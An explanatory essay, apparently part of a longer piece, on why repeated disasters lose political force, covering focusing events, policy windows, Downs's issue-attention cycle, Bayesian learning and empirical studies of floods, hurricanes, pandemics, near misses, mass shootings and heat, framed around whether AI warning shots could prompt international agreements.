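# Crisis habituation: why recurring disasters lose political force, and what that means for AI agreements

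## How disasters gain and lose political force

Crisis habituation occurs when a disaster provokes a weaker political response because similar disasters have happened before. The first large flood or cyberattack of its kind may bring hearings, emergency laws and a new agency, while the tenth brings relief payments and a day or two of headlines. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied how disasters draw governments' attention to problems and how public interest then fades. Psychologists have studied for longer how people and animals respond less and less to a repeated stimulus. Both kinds of research bear on whether a run of disasters makes governments more or less likely to act.

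In debates on artificial intelligence (AI), some people hope that a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that reveals a greater danger, will prompt countries to agree on limits. If several moderate events happen instead of one shocking one, they might build up pressure together, or each might have less political effect than the one before.

Repetition can also strengthen a response, which psychologists call sensitisation. And governments ignore disasters for many reasons unrelated to repetition, such as the expense of the remedy, distrust between rival states, or deadlock between parties in a legislature. To distinguish these cases, we need some terms, most of which come from research on how governments take up some problems and not others.

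### Focusing events

Officials face far more problems than they can attend to, and many of those problems worsen slowly. In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon gave the name "focusing event" to whatever suddenly draws their attention to one. He had interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in the United States, and concluded that statistics alone often failed to move them and that problems "need a little push". Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, sorts Kingdon's pushes into three kinds: a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, and a policy maker's personal experience. The CAT scanner, for example, came to symbolize how expensive machines drove up medical bills.

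Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, narrowed that loose definition in 1997 to cover only disasters. A potential focusing event, in his definition, is sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm or suggests that harm is coming, and the harm affects, or could affect, a definable place or community. Policy makers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. In *During Disaster* (2021), DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, call this definition the gold standard in their field because researchers can measure its parts: deaths, damage and the number of people in the affected area. The definition fits slow emergencies badly. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and experts had expected something like it.

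The term includes "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw. Birkland concedes that researchers can apply the theory only in retrospect, by examining what government discussed for about two years after the event to judge how focal it was.

An event must be rare to meet the definition of a focusing event. Taken strictly, this excludes the tenth ransomware attack of the year, so nobody could use the definition to discover that repetition weakens focusing events, since that would be true by stipulation. The reason for requiring rarity is more useful. An event can change a debate by bringing new information about causes or remedies, but Birkland writes that in fields where disasters come often, the next one adds little except at the margin. The setting also affects how much a disaster shocks people. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil on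 an Alaskan coast that Americans thought of as wilderness. Birkland suspects that the same spill in an industrial area would have shocked people much less, because it would have added to the damage in a place already damaged.

Kingdon, though, thought that events close together could add up, because people who see one event as a fluke may see two as a trend. In Kingdon's interviews with transport specialists, every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the following year. DeLeo and colleagues, citing O'Donovan (2017), go further and argue that policy change tends to come from accumulated experience of a problem rather than from single events. Accumulation, in which pressure builds over several events none of which would have changed policy alone, is the main rival to habituation as a prediction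 of how repeated disasters affect policy. Both can occur in the same series of disasters, since pressure might build over the first three and fade over the next twenty.

### Policy windows

Attention alone does not produce a law. Kingdon explained why with a model of three streams that run through the political system at once. His model draws on the "garbage can" model that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises the earlier model as describing organisations where problems, solutions, participants and chances to decide often exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways.

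The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn of these conditions through statistics, reports on how existing programmes are doing, and focusing events. The policy stream holds the proposals that specialists offer. The politics stream consists of party control of the government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood as politicians read it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy window as an often fleeting opportunity to join the three streams. Joining them takes effort, and Kingdon called the people who do it policy entrepreneurs. They have a favoured measure and wait for a problem to attach it to.

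Governments seldom respond to a disaster by holding an inquiry and then devising a remedy. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone has considered the options from scratch, so the solution has to exist beforehand, and most windows of opportunity close without producing change. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon's line that advocates who miss one "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks. Birkland recounts that the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks was created more than a year afterwards and reported in 2004.

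Repeated disasters may therefore help advocates, largely regardless of public feeling, because a proposal drafted too late for one disaster is ready for the next. But a policy window also depends on favourable politics, which another disaster does not always create.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Kingdon and Birkland explain how a problem arrives. The standard account of how it leaves is older, and comes from the American economist Anthony Downs. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an article on the sudden American enthusiasm for the environment, Downs argued that the public's sense of a domestic "crisis" reflects changes in real conditions less than it reflects a regular cycle of rising interest and then boredom. Downs called it the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in this order:

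1. The pre-problem stage. A bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups may already be alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Conditions are usually far worse at this point than they will be when public interest arrives.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Often because of some dramatic series of events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, the public suddenly sees the problem. Along with the alarm comes confidence that society can solve it fairly soon, without any deep change to itself.
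3. Realising the cost of significant progress. People learn that a real solution would take a great deal of money and would also demand sacrifices from large groups.
4. Gradual decline of intense public interest. Attention wanes, and some other issue is usually entering its own stage of alarmed discovery, with the advantage of being new.
5. The post-problem stage. The issue drifts into a long twilight of lesser attention, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that the surge created almost always survive and often go on having some effect.

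Public interest declines as people realize what solving the problem would require them to give up. Downs was concerned less with money than with who benefits from the problem. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, but they also carry millions of people where they want to go, so a serious attack on smog would fall on many of the people calling for one. Downs wrote that as people realize this, some get discouraged, others feel threatened by the problem and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. Most feel some mixture of these.

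Of these reactions, only boredom resembles habituation, and it is boredom with a subject that everyone has been discussing, not a weaker reaction to a new event. The sequence also doesn't require a second disaster, since one flood and an honest estimate of what it would cost to move the houses would be enough. A fall in public interest after a disaster is therefore not by itself evidence of habituation, because Downs would predict the same fall for a problem that had struck only once.

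Downs thought that only some problems pass through the cycle. These generally have three features, to some degree. First, a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population, suffers from the problem much more than most people do. Second, the suffering comes from social arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. Third, the problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or has lost them. River floods easily meet the first condition, but a pandemic that exposes nearly everyone does not. Downs's own example of excitement does not fit a simple idea of habituation well, because the public paid attention to the causes of riots while television showed them night after night. Interest dropped sharply when the riots stopped, or at least when the intense coverage of them did.

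### What a peak of attention leaves behind

Downs worked from impressions and did not count anything. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, used the official manual of the United States government to code every change in the structure of the federal bureaucracy from March 1933 to July 1982, 2,071 events in all. They classified each event as an initiation (a new organisation), a succession (one organisation replacing another with a similar task) or a termination, then sorted the events by policy area and decade.

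Organisational activity in almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The busiest decade's share of an area's activity ranged from 29 per cent for natural resources to 67 per cent for the environment. Agriculture peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s. To compare this with public attention, Peters and Hogwood used 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. The answers covered twelve policy areas. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of them and in the decade after in four, while social welfare was the only area where government moved first.

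The creation of new organisations, taken alone, followed public opinion less closely. It peaked in the same decade as public concern in five areas, a decade later in four, and a decade earlier in three. Much of the government's work after a surge was reorganising existing bodies. In commerce, successions rose from 38 per cent of the changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s, as officials replaced or merged organisations set up in a hurry under the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's economic recovery programme.

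Peters and Hogwood could test what happens after the peak only in areas with data on both sides of it. In five of these, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. They conclude that activity declines after its peak but does not return to its old level. The figure deserves some caution. Education is among the five, although by their own count its busiest decade was the 1970s, which leaves no later decade to measure. The defence figures depend on the Second World War, with 13 changes recorded for the 1930s, 250 for the 1940s and 81 for the 1950s. The comparison also cannot separate the after-effect of a peak from the general growth of the federal government.

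Decades are also too coarse a measure for testing a theory about brief surges. A burst of concern that lasted six months in 1961 and an agency founded in 1969 would count as simultaneous. The study supports a loose link between public concern and government activity, with government usually acting in the same decade or later, but it doesn't show whether officials acted while the public was still paying attention. Peters and Hogwood recognized that Downs had left this point open. A surge may come to nothing if people discover the cost of solving the problem before a law passes. If they discover it afterwards, the surge has already produced agencies with staff, budgets and clients, which don't disappear when public interest fades.

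Kuhika Gupta and Hank Jenkins-Smith, who reviewed the debate over Downs in 2015, set out related complaints that the cycle has more stages than it needs, leaves out how linked issues can raise or suppress attention to one another, and neglects the power of new institutions to sustain attention. DeLeo and colleagues likewise contrast Downs with Birkland, who argues that a focusing event can bring lasting change in institutions and attitudes. The *Exxon Valdez* spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The contrast is a little unfair to Downs, whose post-problem stage already includes the surviving agencies, but the critics are right to emphasize institutions. The level of public interest a year after a disaster is a poor guide to what the disaster changed, because a few months of intense attention can leave behind an office that works on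 the problem for decades.

Not every such office lasts. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland describes Project Impact, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) began in 1997 to help American communities reduce damage before disasters struck. Many credited it with limiting the harm in Seattle from a 2001 earthquake. The Bush administration ended it that year. Birkland argues that it was easy to end because it was an initiative of FEMA's director, with no mandate from Congress and few local champions.

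Institutions also change the visible political response to later disasters. The Disaster Relief Act of 1950 replaced case-by-case federal aid packages with a general relief law, so a flood could bring federal money without a new act of Congress. This is an example of absorption, the handling of a recurring harm by routine means, such as insurance, response teams and relief funds, so that it no longer calls for a political decision. Someone who counted new relief laws per flood would see the number fall and might blame public indifference, when Congress had already provided for relief.

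### Habituation and similar notions

Writers often confuse habituation with several similar ideas. Strictly, habituation is a weaker response to an event because similar events have happened before. Someone who moves next to a railway wakes at every train in the first week and sleeps through them by the second month. The trains are just as loud, and a smoke alarm would still wake the sleeper, so neither deafness nor exhaustion explains the change.

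Disaster fatigue is a decline in people's concern, giving or willingness to act after many disasters or appeals, which need not be alike. For example, a household might give money after an earthquake in January and a famine in March, then throw away an appeal for flood victims in May. It has had no chance to get used to floods, but it has run low on money or sympathy, which a quiet year might restore.

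With a shifting baseline, people's standard of comparison changes. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the problem in 1995. Each generation of researchers takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures decline from there, so a century-long collapse looks like a modest loss to each generation. These researchers may react as strongly as their predecessors did to any given departure from normal, but they don't notice how far normal itself has moved.

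The sociologist Diane Vaughan's "normalization of deviance" describes how people inside an organisation gradually come to accept breaches of their own standards. Vaughan's case was the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. With each safe return, engineers and managers grew readier to count the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven people died. The public had no part in this process. Public habituation to disasters is stranger, because it happens even though the harm is real and visible each time.

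### Why a treaty is harder to get than a law

A domestic law needs one window of political opportunity in one country, but a treaty needs governments to agree to negotiate, settle on a text and sign it. Each must then ratify it under its own constitution, which in the United States usually requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Most multilateral treaties also bind no one until a set number of states have ratified them. The conference that negotiated the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea opened in 1973 and finished the text in 1982, and the convention came into force in 1994.

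Few surges of public interest last as long as it takes to make a treaty. Birkland notes that opponents of change after a disaster try to slow things down, so that the debate moves from alarm about the problem to the costs of fixing it. Treaty-making causes this delay without any effort from opponents. By the time a text reaches a national legislature, voters may have forgotten the disaster, while the industries that would pay for the remedy have had years to calculate its cost.

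An agreement also requires governments to be attentive at the same time. Suppose the window for a measure is open in each country a fifth of the time, independently of the others. Two countries would then have open windows at the same moment 4 per cent of the time, and five countries about 0.03 per cent. In practice, a disaster that harms or frightens many countries opens several windows at once, so they are not independent. A single disaster that moves twenty governments may therefore do more for an agreement than twenty disasters that each move only the government at home.

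Governments can agree on a treaty soon after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and in September governments adopted a convention that obliged them to warn one another of nuclear accidents with effects across borders. It came into force in October. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the same subject the year before, so negotiators already had something like a draft, and a duty to give warning requires very little of a government. When there is no such draft and the obligations are heavier, a treaty probably has to draw on more than one peak in political attention, with a standing body to maintain the draft in between.

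### Three questions to ask of a recurring disaster

The total response to disasters can rise even as the response to each one falls. If a legislature holds five hearings after each of four storms, and some years later two hearings after each of twenty, the total has doubled while the response per storm has dropped by more than half. The events compared must also be of similar size, since a smaller storm deserves a smaller response.

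People can stop reacting to each new event and still care about the problem, or even care more. *Environment an enduring concern*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed a decade of American polls and found that people rarely named pollution anymore when asked for the biggest problems. Support for environmental protection had held up, so anyone relying only on the "biggest problem" polls would have wrongly concluded that Americans had stopped caring. The institute's *Public opinion on the environment* found much the same in later surveys, with large majorities deeply committed to a safe and healthful environment, although few of them knew the details of the laws in dispute.

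Whether repetition caused a weak response is the hardest question to settle, because cost, rivalry between states, partisan deadlock, absorption and a crowded agenda can each weaken the response to the tenth disaster, and most of them could have weakened the response to the first. For example, the many school shootings in the United States have led to little federal law, but habituation may not be the reason. DeLeo and colleagues attribute the lack of change to conflict. They argue that on a bitterly divided issue, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to leave the others no room. Birkland adds that Congress has little direct power over schools or the content of films and video games, so after the Columbine shooting of 1999 it settled on harsher penalties and money for school security. Both explanations would hold even if Columbine had been the only shooting. The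 case for habituation is stronger where the response to each event shrank while the costs and politics stayed much the same, and stronger still if the response recovered after an unfamiliar kind of event.

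## What repetition does to attention and concern

Repetition could strengthen or weaken the political response to disasters. One prediction is dulling, in which each event of a familiar kind draws less attention and worry than the last. The other is accumulation, in which nine floods without a response help to bring one after the tenth. Both allow for very little to happen after the fifth flood, so an observer watching only the political response could not tell them apart unless a large one eventually arrived. It therefore helps to know how each is supposed to work and what studies have found by measuring people's reactions during a series of disasters.

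### Why each event might matter less

Habituation is among the simplest forms of learning. *Habituation to pain*, a review, traces the first research description of it to 1887. Experimenters have since found regular patterns in very different organisms. *Learning in Plants*, a review of experiments on *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched, lists several that bear on disasters. Organisms habituate faster to frequent stimuli than to widely spaced ones, and faster to weak stimuli than to strong ones. Habituation to one stimulus spreads to similar ones. The response recovers if the stimulus stops for long enough, or after a strong stimulus of a new kind. According to *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, the response also falls faster with each new series of stimuli after a pause.

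If the same patterns held in politics, frequent, moderate disasters would lose their force soonest. A quiet decade or an unfamiliar kind of disaster would restore some of the reaction. But we can't assume that a public habituates as an animal does. These experiments involve a single organism that repeatedly meets nearly the same stimulus. Most citizens only read about the last flood, and some of them were children when the one before it happened.

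Editors can produce the same pattern even if no reader is bored. In 1965 the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge listed features that make a foreign event more likely to become news. One was unexpectedness, and the tenth flood in a decade is less unexpected than the first. Another was continuity, meaning that a subject that has made the headlines tends to stay in the news for a while. A second flood might therefore get more coverage than it would have had alone if it comes a week after the first, but less if it comes three years later.

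When routine relief and insurance absorb a disaster, the response to it can also look weaker. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) describes how this works for American floods. A state's governor writes to the president and names the counties that need help. Presidents have granted about three quarters of these requests. Federal money then pays to clear debris and repair public buildings, and residents can get cheap loans. Between 1990 and 2007, 643 floods went through this procedure, and 92 per cent of the counties in the study had at least one. Since 1968 a federal programme has also sold flood insurance, at prices that don't change when a house floods.

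### Why pressure might build instead

Sensitisation is as familiar in psychology as habituation. People whose homes have been burgled may be startled by noises they used to sleep through. A second event may also change how the public interprets the first, as Kingdon thought happened with air crashes.

Pressure can also build without anyone feeling more strongly. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the American political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner explain that most warnings produce no response because legislators have limited attention and the rules of a legislature make change difficult. Meanwhile, the gap between policy and real conditions grows. When something finally pushes the subject onto the agenda, the government makes up for years of neglect in one large correction. Jones and Baumgartner compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates in place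 until the strain overcomes it.

Their best-known evidence is the size of yearly changes in American federal spending since the late 1940s. If officials weighed many separate signals and adjusted spending in proportion, the changes should roughly follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, because sums of many independent influences usually do. The real distribution has far more tiny changes than that curve, more enormous ones, and fewer moderate ones. This fits a government that ignores signals and then overcorrects, but it doesn't show which signals set off the large changes, and a war or a change of party can also double a budget. The theory also doesn't predict when the correction will come, so nine disasters without a response don't count against it.

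Whether pressure ever gets that far depends on how quickly it fades. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster strikes every year and adds one unit of political pressure, that a tenth of the existing pressure fades each year, and that the legislature acts once pressure reaches five. It acts after the seventh disaster. If a fifth fades each year instead, pressure approaches five but never reaches it. If a tenth fades each year but each disaster also adds a tenth less than the one before, pressure peaks at about 3.9 around the ninth and tenth disasters and then declines even as the disasters continue, so the legislature never acts. Pressure can therefore build to the threshold despite forgetting alone or mild habituation alone, but it may not when the two are combined.

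### What an observer who never gets bored would learn

Some of the weakening can be explained without psychology. It would occur even in an observer who remembers every incident, never tires of the subject, and revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence. She wants to estimate how many incidents of some kind to expect each year. Her starting belief is a gamma distribution with parameters 1 and 10, which has a mean of 0.1 incidents a year, as if she had already seen one incident in ten years. After *n* incidents in *t* years of watching, her estimate is (1 + *n*)/(10 + *t*).

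If one incident happens every year, each one raises her estimate by a smaller proportion relative to what it would have been after a quiet year. At the end of the first year, her estimate is 2/11 instead of 1/11, so the incident doubles it. At the end of the tenth year, after nine earlier incidents, her estimate is 11/20 instead of 10/20, which is only a tenth higher.

Each new incident surprises her less because she has come to think that the problem is worse. She now expects 0.55 incidents a year, more than five times as many as at the start.

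However, ten mild incidents also suggest that incidents of this kind are usually mild. Suppose her starting belief about the share of incidents that are catastrophic is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, as if she had already seen ten incidents, one of them a catastrophe. Its mean is 0.10, and ten mild incidents lower it to 1/20, or 0.05. The number of catastrophes she expects per year is this mean multiplied by the yearly rate of incidents, so it rises from 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 to 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275. She now expects nearly three times as many catastrophes per year, even though she thinks each incident is half as likely to be one.

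| Mild incidents so far, one a year | Rise in the estimated rate from the latest one, against a quiet year | Estimated incidents per year | Estimated share that are catastrophic | Expected catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.091 | 0.0165 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.067 | 0.0267 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.0275 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.0233 |
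| 80 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.0100 |

The last column peaks at the eighth incident and then slowly falls. With these starting beliefs, her estimate of the danger takes eighty mild incidents in eighty years to return to where it began. Even late in the series, a mild incident leaves her estimate higher than a quiet year would have, though by the tenth the difference is small (0.0275 expected catastrophes against 0.0263).

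The same arithmetic can produce accumulation. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 billion and a measure that prevented it entirely would cost $20 million a year. At the start she expects to lose $10 million a year, so the measure isn't worth buying. Her expected annual loss rises to $16.5 million after one incident, which is still too low to justify the measure, and to $20.8 million after a second, which is high enough. The second incident raised her expected loss by less than the first did, but it changed her decision.

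All this assumes that incidents arrive independently at an unknown but constant rate, so one doesn't cause the next. It also assumes that the mix of mild and catastrophic incidents stays constant, and that each incident's severity is independent of the others' severity and of how often incidents occur. If a single fault causes five incidents in a month, she should not count them as five separate pieces of evidence. If the hazard is growing more dangerous, as storms might in a warming climate or AI systems might as they become more capable, old mild incidents are weaker evidence about the next one, and she should not let them halve her estimate.

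Where the assumptions roughly hold, it is reasonable to be less surprised by the tenth event than by the first, and to change one's mind less in response. It is also reasonable to demand less if the government has already taken the measures that the risk justifies. But being less surprised is not a reason to put less effort into the problem. In this example, the case for prevention is much stronger after ten incidents than before any.

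The reaction after a long pause also distinguishes this kind of learning from habituation. Suppose ten quiet years follow the ten incidents, and then another incident happens. It raises her estimate by about 9 per cent, from 11/31 to 12/31, so her reaction has not recovered at all. A habituated animal's reaction would have recovered after a long enough pause. A public that reacts strongly again after every lull has either habituated and recovered, or forgotten the earlier incidents.

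### Flood insurance after repeated floods

Gallagher's study of flood insurance tests something very close to this. American homeowners decide each year whether to buy a policy, and since the price doesn't respond to floods, a change in purchases is a fair sign that worry has changed. Using policy counts for each community from 1980 to 2007, Gallagher compared policies per person before and after large floods, adjusting for differences between communities and for statewide trends in each year.

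Purchases did not change in the years before a flood. They rose 8 per cent in the year of the flood and were 9 per cent up the year after, then declined steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. When a second flood hit the same community, purchases rose and declined in the same way.

An observer with a perfect memory would not behave like this. In Gallagher's version of the model, the estimated chance of a flood in a given year is (*S* + α)/(*t* + α + β), where *S* is the number of years with a flood out of *t* years observed, and α and β describe the starting belief. A new flood adds 1 to *S*, so it raises the estimate by 1/(*t* + α + β), which shrinks as the record grows. With α = 1 and β = 9, for example, a new flood after fifty years of records raises the estimate by 1/60, or 1.7 percentage points, and most of that rise remains a decade later.

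In Gallagher's alternative model, people discount the past, so each year counts for a fraction δ of the year after it. If δ is 0.9, fifty years of records count as much as about ten undiscounted years. A new flood then raises their estimate by 5 points, and the effect fades by about a tenth each year. In simulations with the real flood record, the full-memory model generally predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline, and a model with discounting always fit best.

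Population turnover could produce this discounting even if nobody forgets. On average, 5.5 per cent of a county's residents were new each year, and a model in which people know only about floods since they moved in could also match the data. Purchases also fell back faster in communities with growing populations. But counties with high and low migration did not differ significantly in how they responded to floods, so turnover is at best part of the explanation.

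News coverage had a clear effect on insurance purchases. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one raised their purchases about a third as much as the flooded communities did. Local stations in markets with a large flood broadcast more than three times as many stories about floods as stations elsewhere. Dry communities hundreds of miles away responded as much as those nearby, whether or not the flooded place had a flood history like their own. People seem to have responded more to hearing about floods than to what a particular flood implied about the risk to their own house. They also bought just as much insurance after cheap floods as after costly ones.

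These results fit neither prediction well. The second flood had as much effect as the first, so people had not habituated. But the first flood's effect had faded, or was fading, by the time the second came, so little accumulated. The spacing between floods may explain this. The median county had three large floods in eighteen years, and even under a strict theory of habituation, the response can recover over several years. Monthly floods might have produced a different result.

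### Crises that come close together

Chan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Variability in the psychological impact of four waves of COVID-19*, studied a faster series of crises, Hong Kong's four waves of infection. The first wave began in late January 2020 and the fourth in late November that year. The researchers searched transcripts of 60,775 usable sessions, held between January 2019 and January 2021, from a free text-based counselling service for people aged 11 to 35. They counted how many clients mentioned the pandemic, and how many of those also mentioned symptoms of depression, anxiety, trauma or poor sleep.

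Mentions of the pandemic rose with reported cases in each of the first three waves, but not in the fourth. Based on the first three waves, the researchers' model predicted that sessions mentioning the pandemic would rise from 85 a week to 148 in late November and 156 in early December, well above the actual number. Chan and colleagues interpret this shortfall as habituation, and perhaps as resilience. However, total use of the service also dropped sharply in late November, so part of the fall in mentions may have had nothing to do with the pandemic. Any habituation also came late, as the second wave had prompted more discussion than its case numbers alone would explain.

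Evidence from Florida points towards sensitisation. Garfin, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Repeated Exposure to Hurricanes and Mental Health*, surveyed 1,637 residents in the days around Hurricane Irma's arrival in September 2017. They repeated the survey a month later and again just after Hurricane Michael in October 2018, when 1,113 people answered. The surveys measured post-traumatic stress symptoms on a scale from 1 to 5. People who scored one point higher after Irma scored, on average, 0.42 points higher after Michael, after allowing for earlier diagnoses, losses and hours of media coverage.

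Garfin and colleagues conclude that repeated hurricanes sensitise people, but the details support a narrower claim. Losing property or being injured in Irma was linked to more symptoms after Michael only through the symptoms people already had after Irma. As far as these figures show, people who came through Irma without much distress did not become more fragile. Some people may also react strongly to everything, which would link their symptoms after the two storms even if Irma had changed nothing. The study adjusted for earlier diagnoses of depression and anxiety, but these are a crude measure of temperament.

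The two studies do not really contradict each other. By the end of January 2021, COVID-19 had killed about 200 people in Hong Kong, so most of the young people using the service were probably facing a threat that had not yet hurt anyone close to them. The Floridians who reacted most had lost homes or belongings. We should expect this difference if people get used to weak stimuli faster than to strong ones. However, neither study measured whether people wanted their government to act, and a person in distress may have less energy for politics.

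Habituation is even harder to test for in worldwide attention. Two large earthquakes struck Nepal in 2015, on 25 April and 12 May. For the three-month anniversary, the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, counted each day's articles in 65 languages that mentioned Nepal at least twice. GDELT's *The Nepal Earthquake at Three Months* calls the decline in such coverage "media fatigue". A smaller burst of articles or Twitter posts after the second earthquake would not be enough to show habituation. The first killed nearly 9,000 people and the second a little over 200, so a smaller reaction would have been proportionate. Attention to the first would also have been fading by mid-May even without a second. To detect habituation, researchers would need to compare the second earthquake with one of similar size that had no predecessor.

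### Disasters that nearly happened

Many warnings involve little or no harm, as when a hurricane turns away at the last moment or a bomb fails to explode. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University call such an event a near miss if it had a real chance of ending in disaster and luck prevented it. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations find it hard to learn from near misses because managers count them as successes.

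They and Matthew Cronin then ran experiments on storms and floods with members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters. Participants, only some of whom had a near miss in their past, decided how much flood insurance to buy. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both the public and the experts bought less after a near miss, and some bought none. Participants deciding whether to flee a hurricane were less willing to go if they had earlier escaped harm by chance. This goes further than the observer with a perfect memory would, because participants had information that indicated a high risk, and someone who already knows the odds has no reason to revise them after one lucky escape.

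How people remember a near miss affects whether they prepare for the next disaster. In a later experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants faced a hurricane after learning of a past near miss with no bad consequences, a near miss with obvious signs of harm, or nothing at all. Only the harmless near miss made them less likely to protect themselves. It made them more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the harmless kind "resilient", because people take it as proof that they can cope, and the other kind "vulnerable", because it reminds them of what almost happened. Dillon thinks that near misses change how bad people expect a disaster to be but leave their estimate of its likelihood much the same.

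Airlines appear to make a similar distinction. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American carriers from 1990 to 2007 and found that they became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of serious danger, even though they had strong reasons to pay attention.

Outside the laboratory, the effect on households is less reliable. In July 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached two months later, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a warning because the last one came to nothing. They found none, and the earlier evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions. The experiments are good evidence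 that a harmless escape can make people less cautious, but it is much less clear how strong the effect is when a real storm is coming, officials are urging people to leave and neighbours are packing their cars.

### Gun laws after mass shootings

In *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin tested whether disasters change what legislatures do by comparing firearm bills and laws in American states from 1989 to 2014 with the dates of mass shootings. Legislators did pay attention to the shootings. In the year after one, legislators in the affected state introduced about 15 per cent more firearm bills, and the increase was larger when more people had died. Per death, mass shootings had many times the effect of ordinary gun homicides.

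Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. The study found no significant rise in laws that tightened restrictions, even where Democrats were in control. Legislators did respond to the shootings. They introduced many bills, and some passed laws in the direction their party already favoured. Someone who looked only at new gun restrictions would have seen no clear effect, and might have concluded that legislators had grown used to the shootings.

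The study does not rule out habituation. It estimates the average effect of a shooting over twenty-five years, and that effect could have declined between the first shooting and the twentieth. To detect a decline, researchers would have to track the number of bills per shooting over time, comparing shootings of similar size in states where the same party stayed in power. But the number of new restrictions is a poor measure of attention where the parties disagree about the remedy, because it can stay near zero whether legislators' concern is rising or falling.

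Repetition may also have changed the people who bring the proposals. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that the issue was "politically divisive", but expected that increased organising would mean well-informed supporters of stricter gun control had specific policies ready for each new burst of news. Earlier versions of the movement had not. A movement can grow more capable with each shooting while the public's reaction stays the same or weakens, so surveys of public feeling would miss the change. The movement may still achieve nothing until a different party controls the legislature.

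## Heat, storms and floods

Researchers can measure the effect of repetition more easily with weather than with mass shootings. Weather stations record exposure whether or not anyone pays attention, and unusual weeks come often enough to compare thousands of them. The climate is also changing gradually, so people's idea of normal weather can change with it.

### When unusual heat stops being worth a remark

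Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used Twitter to measure how fast that idea of normal changes. They collected all 2.18 billion posts from March 2014 to November 2016 that carried a location in the continental United States, written by 12.8 million users. They counted a post as being about weather if it contained a word from a fixed list, and checked this method by hand on 6,000 posts.

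They then compared the number of weather posts in each county and week with the temperature, measured as a departure from the county's 1981–1990 average for that week of the year. They measured temperatures over the previous fifteen years in the same way. The comparison adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, regional seasons, national trends and lasting differences between counties. Some places and seasons had warmed much more than others since the 1980s, so the researchers could test whether people's reaction to the same unusual temperature depended on how often they had experienced it before.

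People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season. But people in counties that had been warmer than their 1980s average over the past five years posted less about warm weather and more about cold weather. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C below the 1980s average prompted extra posts when such cold was new, but not after more than five years of it. Cold weather two to eight years earlier cancelled the reaction to current cold, and weather two to four years earlier had the largest effect. The reaction to hot, humid weeks faded even faster, although those estimates were less precise.

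This may be because people had adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners, and the heat no longer bothered them, or because they had come to expect it but suffered just as much. To find out which, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, using two standard programs that compare positive and negative language. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped remarking on weather that still made them unhappy.

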